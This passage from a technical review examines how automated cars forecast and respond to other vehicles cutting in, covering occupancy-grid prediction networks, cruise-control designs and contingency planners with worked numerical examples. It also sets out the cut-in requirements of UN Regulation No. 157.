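P(cell) = 1 − (1 − P₁) · (1 − P₂) · …

If one car has a 30% chance of being in a cell and another has a 20% chance, the merged value is 44%. The vehicles' forecasts are combined only in this last step, so a slow lorry has no direct influence on the forecast for the car behind it.

The data came from 3,730 seconds of motorway driving near Seoul, recorded with a long-range radar and a camera. After two seconds, a version of the network that outputs a position instead of probabilities had a mean error of 1.15 metres along the road and 0.69 metres across it. A Kalman filter on the same data had errors of 10.32 and 5.11 metres. Its sideways error is wider than a lane and almost five times that of the Alcalá group's filter. Kim and colleagues reduced the sideways error by 86% and the Alcalá group by 49%,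 but the Korean network was compared with a much weaker filter, so the larger reduction doesn't mean that it forecasts better.

Another way to fill the cells is to list what each driver might do. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (Nadarajan and Botsch, 2025), which was presented at a conference in 2016 and posted online in December 2025, describes such a method. Expert-written rules give each main manoeuvre a probability, such as 0.7 for following the lane and 0.3 for changing it. Each manoeuvre branches into many variants that end further forward, further back or further to one side, with large deviations less likely than small ones. A physical model of the car calculates each variant's path. A cell's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all variants that place a vehicle there, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if variants making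 up half of the lane-change probability cover a cell, the car contributes 0.15 to it.

Calculating thousands of paths takes too long in traffic, so Nadarajan and Botsch trained a random forest to approximate the result. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples. Theirs takes a grid of the present scene, with the speed, direction and acceleration of whatever occupies each cell, and estimates the future probabilities directly. It can be faster than the researchers' path calculations, but because its training examples came from those calculations and simulated traffic, it cannot learn how real drivers depart from the rules behind them.

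### Forecasting a dynamic grid

The methods so far start from a list of vehicles. *Dynamic Occupancy Grid Prediction for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Hoermann, Bach and Dietmayer, 2017) starts from a dynamic occupancy grid, so its network can also forecast objects that no detector has recognised. The input is a single grid of 901 by 901 cells, each 15 centimetres wide. Each cell holds the evidence that it is occupied, the evidence that it is free, and a velocity. The velocities stand in for earlier grids, which the network does not receive. A CNN with a shrinking and an expanding path, much like a U-net, outputs one map of everything stationary and several maps of moving objects, up to three seconds ahead.

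In such a grid, 99.75% of the cells are static. A network could reach a very low error by predicting that nothing moves, so Hoermann and colleagues give moving objects more weight in training:

weight = 1 + λ · P

Here P is the correct probability that a moving object occupies the cell. In later work, the group set λ to 40, so an error on a cell that a moving object certainly occupies counts 41 times as much as an error on a static cell.

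The researchers compared the network with 900,000 particles that moved ahead at constant velocity. In one scene, a car approached another that was standing still. The particles ran into the standing car, while the network forecast that the driver would slow down. The researchers then copied a pedestrian walking towards the road from another recording into a scene, and the network forecast that an oncoming car would approach more slowly. This is better evidence of learned interaction than the Alcalá comparison of network depths, because the pedestrian was the only change to the scene.

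*Long-Term Occupancy Grid Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Schreiber, Hoermann and Dietmayer, 2018) added a memory, using convolutional LSTMs. These store their memory as a small map and compute their gates with sliding filters, so the network retains what was where. One LSTM reads five grids covering half a second, and another continues from its memory to forecast the grid 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds ahead. This network had 15 million adjustable numbers, against more than 220 million in the earlier one, and performed slightly better at low false-alarm rates.

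A further version also had convolutional LSTMs in the skip connections. It could forecast a pedestrian who had disappeared from view, whereas the version with ordinary skip connections lost track of the pedestrian.

The F1 score was 88.7% for forecasts half a second ahead and 80.9% for forecasts two seconds ahead. When the researchers trained the network at one position and tested it at another, the scores fell to 85.8% and 72.9%, so changing the scene lowered the score more for the longer forecast. Both studies used a parked car at a busy urban location. When the car is moving, the static scene also shifts relative to it.

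A forecast of occupancy alone doesn't distinguish a car from a pedestrian. *Vehicle Motion Forecasting using Prior Information and Semantic-assisted Occupancy Grid Maps* (Asghar, Diaz-Zapata and colleagues, 2023) therefore marks which grid cells belong to vehicles, adds a road map and forecasts only the vehicles. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues, February 2026) combines this with a forecast of general occupancy. Its network takes dynamic grids from lidar and vehicle markings from cameras, and forecasts the vehicles, the occupancy of everything else and a flow, up to 2.5 seconds ahead.

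The flow is an arrow in each cell that points back to where the cell's contents were half a second earlier. Because the arrows point backward, cells in two different places can share an origin, so the forecast can include two possible future positions for one car. Forward arrows would allow each cell only one destination. The software starts with the detected vehicles and uses the arrows to move them from one forecast to the next. Training penalises any difference between the resulting maps and the correct ones, which helps keep the flow and occupancy forecasts consistent.

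The whole process takes 80 milliseconds. But the map is only 60 metres square with the ego vehicle in the middle, so it extends just 30 metres ahead, which is a gap of less than one second at 120 km/h.

| Work | Source of the map | Longest forecast | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020 | Drone camera | 3 s | Motorway |
| Izquierdo and colleagues, 2022 | Lidar, radar and cameras | 2 s | Motorway |
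| Kim and colleagues | Radar and camera | 2 s | Motorway |
| Nadarajan and Botsch | Simulation | 2 s in the example shown | Simulated roads |
| Hoermann and colleagues | Lidar | 3 s | City |
| Schreiber and colleagues | Lidar | 2 s | City |
| Asghar and colleagues, 2023 | Lidar | 2.5 s | City |
| Asghar and colleagues, 2026 | Lidar and cameras | 2.5 s | City |

Only DRIVERTIVE's test-track map was made from radar alone. The grid that Hoermann and colleagues use can also take radar data, but their experiments didn't include any. How well these networks would perform with radar's ghost detections and poor angular resolution is therefore mostly unknown.

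### A car drifting at 0.8 m/s

Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a car in the right-hand lane is half a metre left of the lane's centre, so the middle of the car is 1.25 metres from the line on its left. The car is moving left at 0.8 m/s, towards the ego vehicle's lane.

At constant velocity, the car reaches the line after 1.56 seconds. After two seconds it is 2.1 metres from the centre of its old lane, 35 centimetres past the line, so extrapolation predicts a cut-in. It predicts the same for every car that drifts this fast from this position, including those whose drivers are about to correct their course. Noise can also change the prediction. If the measured sideways speed is 0.3 m/s too low, the forecast position is only 1.5 metres from the centre, and extrapolation no longer predicts a cut-in.

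Now suppose that in similar recorded scenes six drivers out of ten completed the lane change and were about 3 metres from the old lane's centre two seconds later. The other four had steered back to the centre. Neither group was near the extrapolated 2.1 metres. A network that outputs a single position and minimises its squared error would do no better, since its best answer is the average:

0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 m

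That puts the car almost exactly on the line.

On a forecast map, with squared error as the loss, the best value for each pixel is its average over the possible futures, so a blob with a peak of 0.6 appears in the ego vehicle's lane and one with a peak of 0.4 in the right-hand lane. (Taking the root of the error, as the 2022 version does, favours the more common future.) But the six drivers who changed lane didn't all end up in the same place, and averaging their positions flattens the blob. If the positions have a bell-shaped spread, the peak is:

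peak = P · σ₁ / √(σ₁² + s₁²) · σ₂ / √(σ₂² + s₂²)

P is the probability of the manoeuvre. The blob's drawn size is σ₁ = 2.5 metres along the road and σ₂ = 0.9 metres across it, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the final positions in the same directions. With s₁ = 1.5 metres and s₂ = 0.5 metres, the two fractions multiply to 0.75, so the peaks are 0.45 in the ego vehicle's lane and 0.30 in the vehicle's original lane.

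Both are below the 0.5 that the Alcalá software requires before it records a position, so the list of positions made from the map omits the car, even though the map shows that a cut-in is more likely than not. A system that uses the forecast to trigger a response would do better to check the map's values in its own lane directly, with a lower threshold.

### Blurred and vanishing vehicles

Blurring alone can make a vehicle disappear from the forecast map, even when its manoeuvre is certain. The range of possible positions grows with time. When it reaches 3 metres along the road and 1 metre across it, the peak for a car that will certainly keep its lane falls to 0.43. Feeding a forecast back into the network as if it were a measured map extends the forecast horizon, but Izquierdo and colleagues noted in 2020 that the quality drops because the input is already degraded.

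Asghar and colleagues (2023) took 1,522 moving vehicles from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from city streets, and counted how many were still on the forecast map after 2.5 seconds. Three networks that forecast general occupancy kept 72%, 71% and 61% of them. Their own network, which also used the road map, kept 86% with hand-made vehicle labels and 83% with labels from a lidar detector. The test was lenient, because a vehicle counted as kept if a single cell with a probability above 0.1 overlapped its true position.

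The three general networks kept between 82% and 88% of parked vehicles in their forecasts. Moving vehicles disappear more often because their future positions are less certain, and the position of a car about to cut in is among the least certain. Small objects can also disappear. In the 2026 system, pedestrians soon faded from the forecast occupancy but remained in the maps obtained by following the flow.

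A network can keep more vehicles in its forecast by marking more of the map as occupied, but some of that space will be empty. On nuScenes, the 2026 network recovered more of the moving vehicles than its competitors, but its overall overlap with the true vehicle positions was the lowest of the four networks tested. Asghar and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the network's tendency to mark too much space as occupied. On a motorway, space wrongly marked as occupied in front of a car can cause a false alarm.

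### A small average error and a missed lane change

After three seconds on highD, the six-level Alcalá network had a sideways error of only 7 centimetres. Suppose that out of 100 vehicles, 99 keep their lane and the network forecasts each to within 4 centimetres. The last one changes lane, and the network places it 3 metres from where it ends up. The mean absolute error is:

(99 × 0.04 + 1 × 3) / 100 = 0.07 m

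So a model can have a mean absolute error of 7 centimetres and still miss the only lane change in the sample. The root-mean-square error for the same 100 vehicles would be 30 centimetres, which is large enough to be some sign of a bad forecast. It is unclear which measure the published 7 centimetres is, because the 2020 paper calls its figures absolute errors and the 2022 paper prints the same numbers as root-mean-square errors. If the 2020 label is right, the comparison with the seven other models on highD is unfair, because their figures are root-mean-square errors, which are never smaller than mean absolute errors for the same forecasts and are usually larger.

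The average error looks even better because the software can only match positions it has extracted. A car that has faded below 0.5 therefore adds no error, and the hardest cases are the most likely to be left out.

A network can also get a good grid score while forecasting movement poorly, because most occupied cells belong to walls, parked cars and other things that stay put. Hoermann and colleagues found that their network correctly identified 81% of the occupied cells even without counting its forecasts of movement. In the 2026 comparison on nuScenes, an older video-prediction network called PredNet had the best overlap score for vehicles in general, 0.44, but its recall for moving vehicles, weighted by the forecast probabilities, was 0.18, compared with 0.54 for the new network.

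A forecaster meant for cut-ins needs a separate score for vehicles that change lanes, including those it loses. Izquierdo and colleagues show two examples in which their network forecast a natural path for a lane change, but they don't report its error for lane changes as a group.

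## How does a forecast make the car slow down?

A forecast changes the car's speed only through the controller, the software that sets the accelerator and brakes. A trigger can start a response only when the forecast probability passes a threshold. Alternatively, the controller can receive the probability continuously, so that the car slows slightly when a cut-in is possible and more as it becomes likely.

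### Triggers

With a classifier, the trigger fires when the probability of a lane change into the ego vehicle's lane exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. With a forecast map, the software compares the threshold with the highest value in the ego vehicle's lane ahead. In the earlier example of the drifting car, that value was 0.45, so a threshold of 0.4 would start the response and a threshold of 0.5 would not. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues used a trigger of this kind in DRIVERTIVE, where the U-net's forecast set off the response to critical cut-ins.

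A single frame is weak evidence, so designers often require the probability to stay above the threshold for several frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would all be wrong about once in 8,000 times. In practice, consecutive frames are similar, so the benefit is much smaller. Waiting for the second and third frames adds a delay of 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second, in which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 7 metres.

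The trigger also needs a rule for switching off. If the same threshold started and ended the response, a probability fluctuating around it would make the car brake and release repeatedly. A lower threshold for ending the response prevents this.

Once the trigger has fired, the car can brake or steer away. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues set up their test car to do both. In one set-up, the next lane was unavailable, so the car had to slow down and follow the merging vehicle. In the other, the car checked that the next lane was free and moved into it. In Raiyn's *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025), the car brakes first and changes lane only if braking is not enough or the surrounding traffic makes it impractical.

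The strength of the response can still vary after a trigger. Raiyn compares the gap d with a required distance D, and the time to collision TTC with a safe value T. In simplified form:

share of full braking = the larger of (D − d) / D and (T − TTC) / T

Suppose the gap is 20 metres and should be 30, and the time to collision is 3 seconds and should be 4. The shortfalls are 33% and 25%, so the car brakes at a third of its maximum.

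Raiyn's trigger, as printed, treats a situation as safe only if there is enough room both sideways and lengthwise. A car driving alongside in the next lane has enough room sideways but none lengthwise, so the rule would make the ego vehicle brake even if that car stayed in its lane. The rule therefore makes sense only for measuring the danger of a cut-in that another method has already predicted.

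### A small picture from one radar and one camera

In 2017, Lee and colleagues built a cruise control that uses the forecast probability itself. Their data came from three cars, each with one radar and one camera, driving straight ahead on public roads. Mando's commercial software combined both sensors' measurements into a list of vehicles with positions and speeds, which the researchers redrew as a simple top-view image.

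The image covers 50 metres of road ahead and 5 metres to either side. It has two channels, and every pixel is either 0 or 1. One channel shows each vehicle as a rectangle of 4 by 1.6 metres, and the other shows the lane lines. In the version the researchers chose, the image is 50 by 50 pixels, so each pixel covers 1 metre along the road but only 20 centimetres across it. A car is therefore 4 pixels long and 8 pixels wide.

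The software stacks five images taken 0.4 seconds apart to show 1.6 seconds of movement. The stack contains 25,000 zeros and ones, about a sixth as many values as the camera composites that the Alcalá group gave its networks.

The input is simple enough for a small network, with two convolutional layers, a step that halves the picture's length and width, and three fully connected layers. The network classifies the input as lane keeping, left cut-in or right cut-in. In a "left cut-in", a vehicle moves left into the ego vehicle's lane from the lane on its right.

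Lee and colleagues compared seven versions on a small validation set, where accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%. The version whose picture was closest to the road's true proportions scored lowest, which they took as evidence that stretching the picture sideways helps. But that version also used differently spaced images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shape.

### Less weight near an uncertain label

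A human expert labelled every frame, but nobody can say exactly in which frame a lane change begins. An error of one or two frames in the label would penalise the network for a reasonable answer. Lee and colleagues therefore give frames near a change of label less weight in training:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−n))

Here n is the number of frames to the nearest label change. The weight is 0.5 at the change, 0.73 one frame away and 0.98 four frames away. The recordings contain 20 frames a second, so the correction matters only within about 0.2 seconds of the change. The weight multiplies the training error, just as the Alcalá group's class weights do.

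Another term in that error keeps the network's internal numbers small, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual examples. The researchers also added mirror images of the recordings, with "left" and "right" swapped, and copies with the scene shifted along the road.

### Following an imaginary car

The software then chooses what the controller should follow. It sorts vehicles by whether they are in the ego vehicle's lane, the lane to its left or the lane to its right. The leader is the nearest vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane. The software treats the nearest vehicle in a neighbouring lane as the merging car only if the probability of a cut-in from that side has reached a threshold, so even this continuous method contains a trigger.

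The network Lee and colleagues describe produces one set of probabilities for the whole scene, not one for each vehicle. If two cars are in the right-hand lane and the farther one is about to merge, the software would respond to the nearer one. The Alcalá group avoids this problem by using a separate picture for each vehicle.

The controller follows neither the leader nor the merging car, but an imaginary car between them. If P is the probability of the cut-in:

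position = (1 − P) · leader's position + P · merging car's position

speed = (1 − P) · leader's speed + P · merging car's speed

Suppose the leader is 40 metres ahead at 14 m/s, the merging car is 15 metres ahead at 11 m/s, and P is 0.82:

position = 0.18 × 40 + 0.82 × 15 = 19.5 m

speed = 0.18 × 14 + 0.82 × 11 = 11.5 m/s

A commercial system would follow the leader at 40 metres and then switch in a single step to the merging car at 15 metres. The imaginary car instead moves closer gradually as P rises, which gives the controller time to brake gradually.

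How the ego vehicle responds depends on its desired gap. Suppose it also drives at 14 m/s and should stay 5 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel behind the car ahead, a total of 26 metres. With only the leader to follow, its gap is 14 metres longer than it needs. The imaginary car is closer than 26 metres when P exceeds 0.56. When P is 0.82, the gap is 6.5 metres too short and shrinking at 2.5 m/s, so the controller brakes.

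However, the imaginary car is an average of two possible futures, like the single forecast position that ends up on the lane line. At P = 0.5 it is 27.5 metres ahead. That distance alone is no reason to brake, even though there is an even chance that a car will soon be 15 metres ahead. The only reason to slow down is that the imaginary car is slightly slower.

The controller's safety limit, the minimum distance the ego vehicle must keep behind its target, is also measured from the imaginary car. It therefore protects the distance to a real car only when the prediction is certain. In the example, the imaginary car is 4.5 metres beyond the merging one, so a 5-metre minimum would by itself allow the ego vehicle to come within half a metre of the merging car. The controller would normally brake long before that because it also tries to keep the desired gap, and the distance between the imaginary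 car and the merging one shrinks as P approaches 1.

### The rule for an empty lane

If the ego vehicle has no leader, there is nothing to average with the merging car. Lee and colleagues' rule for this case sets the leader's position to zero and its speed to the speed the driver has chosen. A position of zero is the ego vehicle's own position, so with the same merging car the result is:

0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 15 = 12.3 m

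The imaginary car is now closer than the real one, and it gets closer as the cut-in becomes less likely. At P = 0.5, it is only 7.5 metres ahead. The distance term would then cause harder braking for a doubtful cut-in than for a certain one, which is the opposite of the method's purpose.

Putting the missing leader far away doesn't solve the problem. In *Lane-change Intention Estimation for Car-following Control in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2019) enter any missing vehicle in their data at a distance of 150 metres. If the blending formula used that value, the imaginary car would be too far away to cause any braking until P was above 0.9. A more neutral choice would be the desired gap, here 26 metres, because a leader at that distance wouldn't make the car speed up or slow down.

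| Probability of the cut-in | Missing leader at 0 m | At 150 m | At the desired gap of 26 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 m | 82.5 m | 20.5 m |
| 0.82 | 12.3 m | 39.3 m | 17.0 m |
| 1 | 15 m | 15 m | 15 m |

The published rule may be a writing error rather than a programming error. The simulated car never braked very hard in the tests, so either the program didn't follow the published rule or the car had another car ahead of it in most of the test scenes.

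### Predictive control

Lee and colleagues use model predictive control to follow the imaginary car. The controller contains a simple model of the ego vehicle, including the delay between a command and the resulting acceleration. At every step, it searches for the series of commands that gives the lowest total cost over the next half second:

cost = a · (gap − desired gap)² + b · (difference in speed)² + c · (discomfort)

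The discomfort term stands for separate penalties on large commands, sudden changes in the commands and strong acceleration. The numbers a, b and c set the priorities. The car must not exceed the driver's chosen speed and must keep at least the minimum distance from its target. It may exceed the comfort limits, but this carries a high penalty, so the controller does it only when it has few alternatives.

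The controller carries out only the first command of the series. It then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation, so an error in the model has little time to build up.

The controller looks half a second ahead and assumes that the imaginary car keeps a constant speed. This is reasonable over such a short time, but the controller can't plan for a car that will arrive in three seconds. The system anticipates lane changes only through the network's probability, which moves the imaginary car closer before the real one has changed lane.

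### More comfort, but no measurable gain in safety

Lee and colleagues had 80 recorded lane changes, each in a clip of about 10 to 20 seconds. They held out seven for the final test and used the rest for training and validation. For each test clip, they rebuilt the scene in simulation and drove an ego vehicle through it.

The comparison used the same controller with three ways of choosing the target. One used the CNN. Another used a hidden Markov model, which treats the driver's intention as a hidden state and estimates it from the measurements. The third was Mando's commercial rule, which switches to the merging car once it is fully inside the lane. The table shows averages over the seven clips.

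| | CNN | Hidden Markov model | Commercial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 81.1% | – |
| Peak jerk | 3.94 m/s³ | 6.31 m/s³ | 7.67 m/s³ |
| Peak deceleration | 1.73 m/s² | 1.79 m/s² | 1.76 m/s² |
| Highest inverse time to collision | 0.20 per second | 0.21 per second | 0.21 per second |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. The CNN roughly halved jerk compared with the commercial rule. The car braked about as hard with the CNN, the commercial rule and the hidden Markov model, but the braking built up more gradually with the CNN. In one example, the CNN switched to the merging car half a second before the commercial rule did. The hidden Markov model switched even sooner, before the human expert's label, and this also produced more jerk than the CNN.

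The inverse time to collision is the closing speed divided by the gap, so a higher value means more danger. It hardly differed among the three methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that the scenes were not risky enough to show a difference, since the ego vehicle always had room to slow down gently. The measure is also flawed because it uses whatever target the controller is following. Under the commercial rule, that target is the old leader until the merging car is fully inside the lane, so the measure leaves out the merging car when it matters most. With the CNN, the target can be the imaginary car. In the worked example, the inverse time to collision is 0.13 per second for the imaginary car and 0.20 for the real one. The test therefore shows a gain in comfort but can't show whether the car was safer.

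The test also used only seven clips. The hidden Markov model's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 17 percentage points across the clips, so the 9-point gap between it and the CNN could be due to chance. The difference in jerk between the CNN and the commercial rule is larger relative to its spread, so it is more likely to be real. Every clip contained a lane change, so the test couldn't measure how often the car would slow down for a vehicle that stayed in its lane.

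The simulation covered only straight roads because the researchers could not reconstruct the ego vehicle's position well enough on bends. They also left out speeds above 50 mph (80 km/h), where they expected the car would usually have enough room to slow down. The recorded vehicles could not react to the simulated car, and the planned tests on public roads had not yet taken place.

### A probability that behaves like a trigger

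Zhang and colleagues also make the controller follow an imaginary car, but they set its cut-in probability to exactly zero below a threshold. They train one hidden Markov model on lane changes and another on lane keeping, and compute the ratio R of how well the two fit the recent measurements. Above the threshold R₀, the probability is:

P = tanh(10 · (R − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀))

R₁ is the highest ratio in the training data, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The factor of 10 makes the rise very steep, so P reaches 0.76 when R is a tenth of the way from the threshold to the maximum, and 0.96 at a fifth of the way. P therefore works almost like an on/off switch, and it is better understood as a measure of how strongly to respond than as the frequency of real cut-ins.

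The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the lane-keeping examples in the training data caused a false alarm. On the test data, the false-alarm rates were 6.9% and 7.8% for the two American motorways in their recordings. A threshold tuned on one set of drivers can cause more false alarms than intended with another, even on the same road.

In tests of the controller on 292 simulated scenes, the car collided in 48 without any prediction, in 36 when the models used only the target vehicle's own movement, and in 18 when they also used the surrounding vehicles. This is better evidence of a safety benefit than Lee and colleagues' test, but the baseline seems unusually weak, since the recorded drivers presumably got through the same scenes without crashing. The stated limit on jerk is 0.3 m/s³, and a car that obeyed it literally would need 13 seconds to build up a deceleration of 4 m/s².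 A car that can't brake quickly benefits greatly from an early warning, so the reduction in collisions may be much smaller for a car with normal brakes.

### Making room behind the leader

A forecast of positions can also supply the probability. Kazemi, Mahjoub and colleagues (2018), in *A Learning-based Stochastic MPC Design for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, work with cars that exchange their position, speed and steering angle by radio. A network forecasts the neighbouring car's position for each tenth of the next second, as a rectangle that should contain the car with 90% confidence. The software checks how much of each rectangle overlaps the area that the ego vehicle needs to keep free ahead:

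P = overlapping area / area of the rectangle

P is the highest of the ten values. If half of one rectangle lies in the protected area and the others overlap it less, P is 0.5. This treats every position in the rectangle as equally likely, which is a rough approximation.

The controller then treats the leader as closer than it really is:

apparent distance = real distance / (2 − exp(−α · P))

α sets how sensitive the response is to P. When P is 0, the apparent distance equals the real distance. When P is 1 and α is large, it is half the real distance, so the ego vehicle falls back until it has twice its usual gap and the other car can fit in. With a leader at 40 metres and α = 5, the apparent distance is 28.7 metres at P = 0.1, 22.5 metres at 0.3 and 20.2 metres at 0.82. Most of the response happens while a cut-in is still unlikely. That suits a car that only has to open a gap gently, but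 it would make the car fall back often in dense traffic.

Kazemi and colleagues simulated a car driving at 27 m/s in a line of cooperating vehicles. During an average cut-in, the gap fell at most 10 metres short of the desired distance with a predictive controller, compared with 17 metres for a controller without prediction. If the predictive controller finds no solution within its limits, it can brake as hard as the car allows. The comparison covers only one average and one abrupt cut-in. A car relying only on its own sensors also would not receive the other driver's steering angle.

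*LSTM-based Preceding Vehicle Behaviour Prediction during Aggressive Lane Change for ACC Application* (Singh, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2023) uses an LSTM that outputs an acceleration for the ego vehicle instead of a probability. The network takes the positions and speeds of both cars as input and learned from German drivers in the same situation. The paper reports an accuracy of 98.5%, but this measures how closely the network copies human drivers, not how well it avoids collisions.

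### Two plans with the same beginning

An alternative to averaging the two futures is to plan for each of them. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, use a controller that works out several plans at once. The plans must share the same commands up to a branching time, because the car doesn't yet know which future it is in. After that they can differ. In the worked example, the controller would minimise:

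0.82 · cost of the plan for a cut-in + 0.18 · cost of the plan for no cut-in

The ego vehicle might first ease off the accelerator, which suits both the plan for a cut-in and the plan for no cut-in. It then brakes if the other car moves over and speeds up again if it doesn't. The formula still takes an average, but of penalties instead of positions. The cut-in plan must keep a safe distance from where the merging car would actually be, even if a cut-in is unlikely.

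The branching time is hard to choose because branching early may commit the car to the wrong plan, while waiting too long may leave it unable to carry out either one. At one simulated intersection, the predictions needed 1.7 seconds to become clear enough, but the car could keep both original plans open for only 0.9 seconds. The software therefore replaced the faster plan with a more cautious one that allowed a longer wait.

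Bouzidi and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which the ego vehicle had to merge into a gap. A controller that planned only for the most likely future completed 87 merges and collided six times. One that made a single plan to suit the four most likely futures never collided, but it gave up on 13 merges. A controller that planned two branches completed 96 merges and gave up on four, without a collision. The researchers didn't test cut-ins, but cut-ins involve the same trade-off between overlooking a less likely future and being too cautious.

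Each added vehicle multiplies the number of possible futures. Bouzidi and colleagues merge plans that leave the car similar room to drive. Their software took less than a tenth of a second in a scene with 12 other road users. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is still hard to make contingency planning methods in general run fast enough in dense traffic with hidden vehicles.

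### Steering away from a close cut-in

Some recent planners respond mainly by steering. *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a network trained on highD to propose the ego vehicle's speed for the next three seconds. A second program uses the predicted paths of the surrounding vehicles to find a corridor that will stay free, then calculates a smooth path through it with at least 30 centimetres to spare on either side. It repeats this every 100 milliseconds, and each round takes about 54 milliseconds.

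In one scene from highD, the ego vehicle drives at 32 m/s and a car 7 m/s slower moves in from the left. The planner starts a lane change 1.5 seconds before the other car crosses the line. In a closer cut-in, the other car is almost level with the ego vehicle when the other car reaches the line. The ego vehicle starts moving to the right one second after the other car begins its lane change and finishes 3.5 seconds later, at a nearly constant speed. Lu and colleagues argue that emergency braking could have caused a rear-end collision in both scenes.

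The reported peak acceleration for the closer cut-in is below 0.5 m/s². This figure must refer only to changes in speed, since moving 3.5 metres sideways in 3.5 seconds requires a peak sideways acceleration of at least 1.1 m/s². The manoeuvre is still fairly gentle, but it depends on a free lane to the right.

Without such a lane, the planner can slow down for a cut-in only if the network proposes a lower speed, because its second program can change only the car's sideways position. If that program finds no gap wide enough, it shortens the plan to the part that is still possible instead of adding a braking command. The planner found a usable path throughout 97% of 6,900 test scenes. It assumes that the predicted paths of the other vehicles are accurate.

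### A safety controller behind the forecast

Magdici and Althoff point out in *Adaptive Cruise Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles* that predictive control can't guarantee a safe distance, because its assumptions about what the leading vehicle will do may be wrong. They therefore add a second controller, which they have mathematically proved safe and which engages gradually when necessary.

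*Resilience in Platoons of Cooperative Heterogeneous Vehicles* (2023) describes such a check. Before the car carries out a new command, the software simulates the car carrying out the command and then making an emergency stop, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. The aim is to keep enough distance for the car to stop safely even then.

A car that cuts in may already be closer than the safe distance when it arrives. The design has a separate controller for this case, which restores the safe distance within a specified time, provided that the merging car doesn't brake harder than an assumed limit.

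## How soon must a car respond to a cut-in?

No car can avoid every cut-in collision, because another driver can always move over too late for braking to help. Regulators therefore need to separate the collisions an automated car must avoid from those it could not have prevented. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this by comparing the car with a "competent and careful" human driver.

The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver's input. They may operate only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h.

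Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For cut-ins, every system must satisfy a formula in the main text. An annex adds two simulated drivers as guidance. If a simulated driver could avoid a collision by braking, that collision counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too.

### The formula in the main text

The formula applies when the merging car is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps a constant speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a reference point, which is the moment its front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The ego vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that point is long enough:

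time to collision > v / (2 · 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is a deceleration in m/s². Multiplying both sides by v turns the condition into a distance:

gap > v² / 12 + 0.35 · v

The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to lose its excess speed when braking at 6 m/s². The second is the distance it closes in 0.35 seconds, which allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the two terms add up to 11.8 metres.

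The requirement for 0.72 seconds of visible movement excludes the most abrupt cut-ins. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane must move 1.15 metres sideways to reach the reference point. If it moves sideways faster than 1.6 m/s, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds, and the formula does not apply, however large the gap is. The ego vehicle must still try to reduce the risk and may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

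### A driver who waits and then brakes hard

The first simulated driver, "Performance model 1", ignores small sideways movements by the other car, because every car wanders a little within its lane. Once the other car moves farther than that, the driver takes a fixed time to respond and then brakes hard.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal wandering | Up to 0.375 m from the lane's centre |
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s |
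| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Build-up to full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² |
| Condition for braking | Time to collision below 2 s |

(Full braking rises to 0.85 g once the other car is completely in front of the ego vehicle.)

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the right-hand lane drives at 20 m/s. The other car starts in the middle of its lane, 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and moves left at a steady 1 m/s.

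| Time | Moved sideways | Gap | Simulated driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 25.0 m | Sees nothing unusual |
| 0.375 s | 0.375 m | 21.3 m | Starts to perceive the cut-in |
| 0.775 s | 0.775 m | 17.3 m | Has recognised the risk |
| 1.525 s | 1.525 m | 9.8 m | Starts to brake |
| 2.125 s | 2.125 m | 4.2 m | Brakes fully |
| 3.14 s | 3.14 m | 0.3 m | Has matched the other car's speed |

The simulated driver avoids the collision by less than 30 centimetres. By this model's standard, the cut-in is preventable down to a starting gap of 24.7 metres. With a gap of 22 metres, the simulated driver hits the other car at a closing speed of 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), so an automated car that also crashed from that gap would not have failed the standard.

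The formula in the main text gives a slightly different boundary. The tyre reaches the reference point after 1.15 seconds, so a gap of 11.8 metres at that moment corresponds to a gap of 23.3 metres at the start. If the cut-in starts at a gap between 23.3 and 24.7 metres, the automated car has to avoid a collision that the simulated driver would not avoid.

### How the scenario changes the verdict

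The boundary depends on how fast the merging car moves sideways. The table shows the gap the simulated driver needs when the side of the merging car reaches the line, with full braking kept at 0.774 g.

| Closing speed | Sideways at 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
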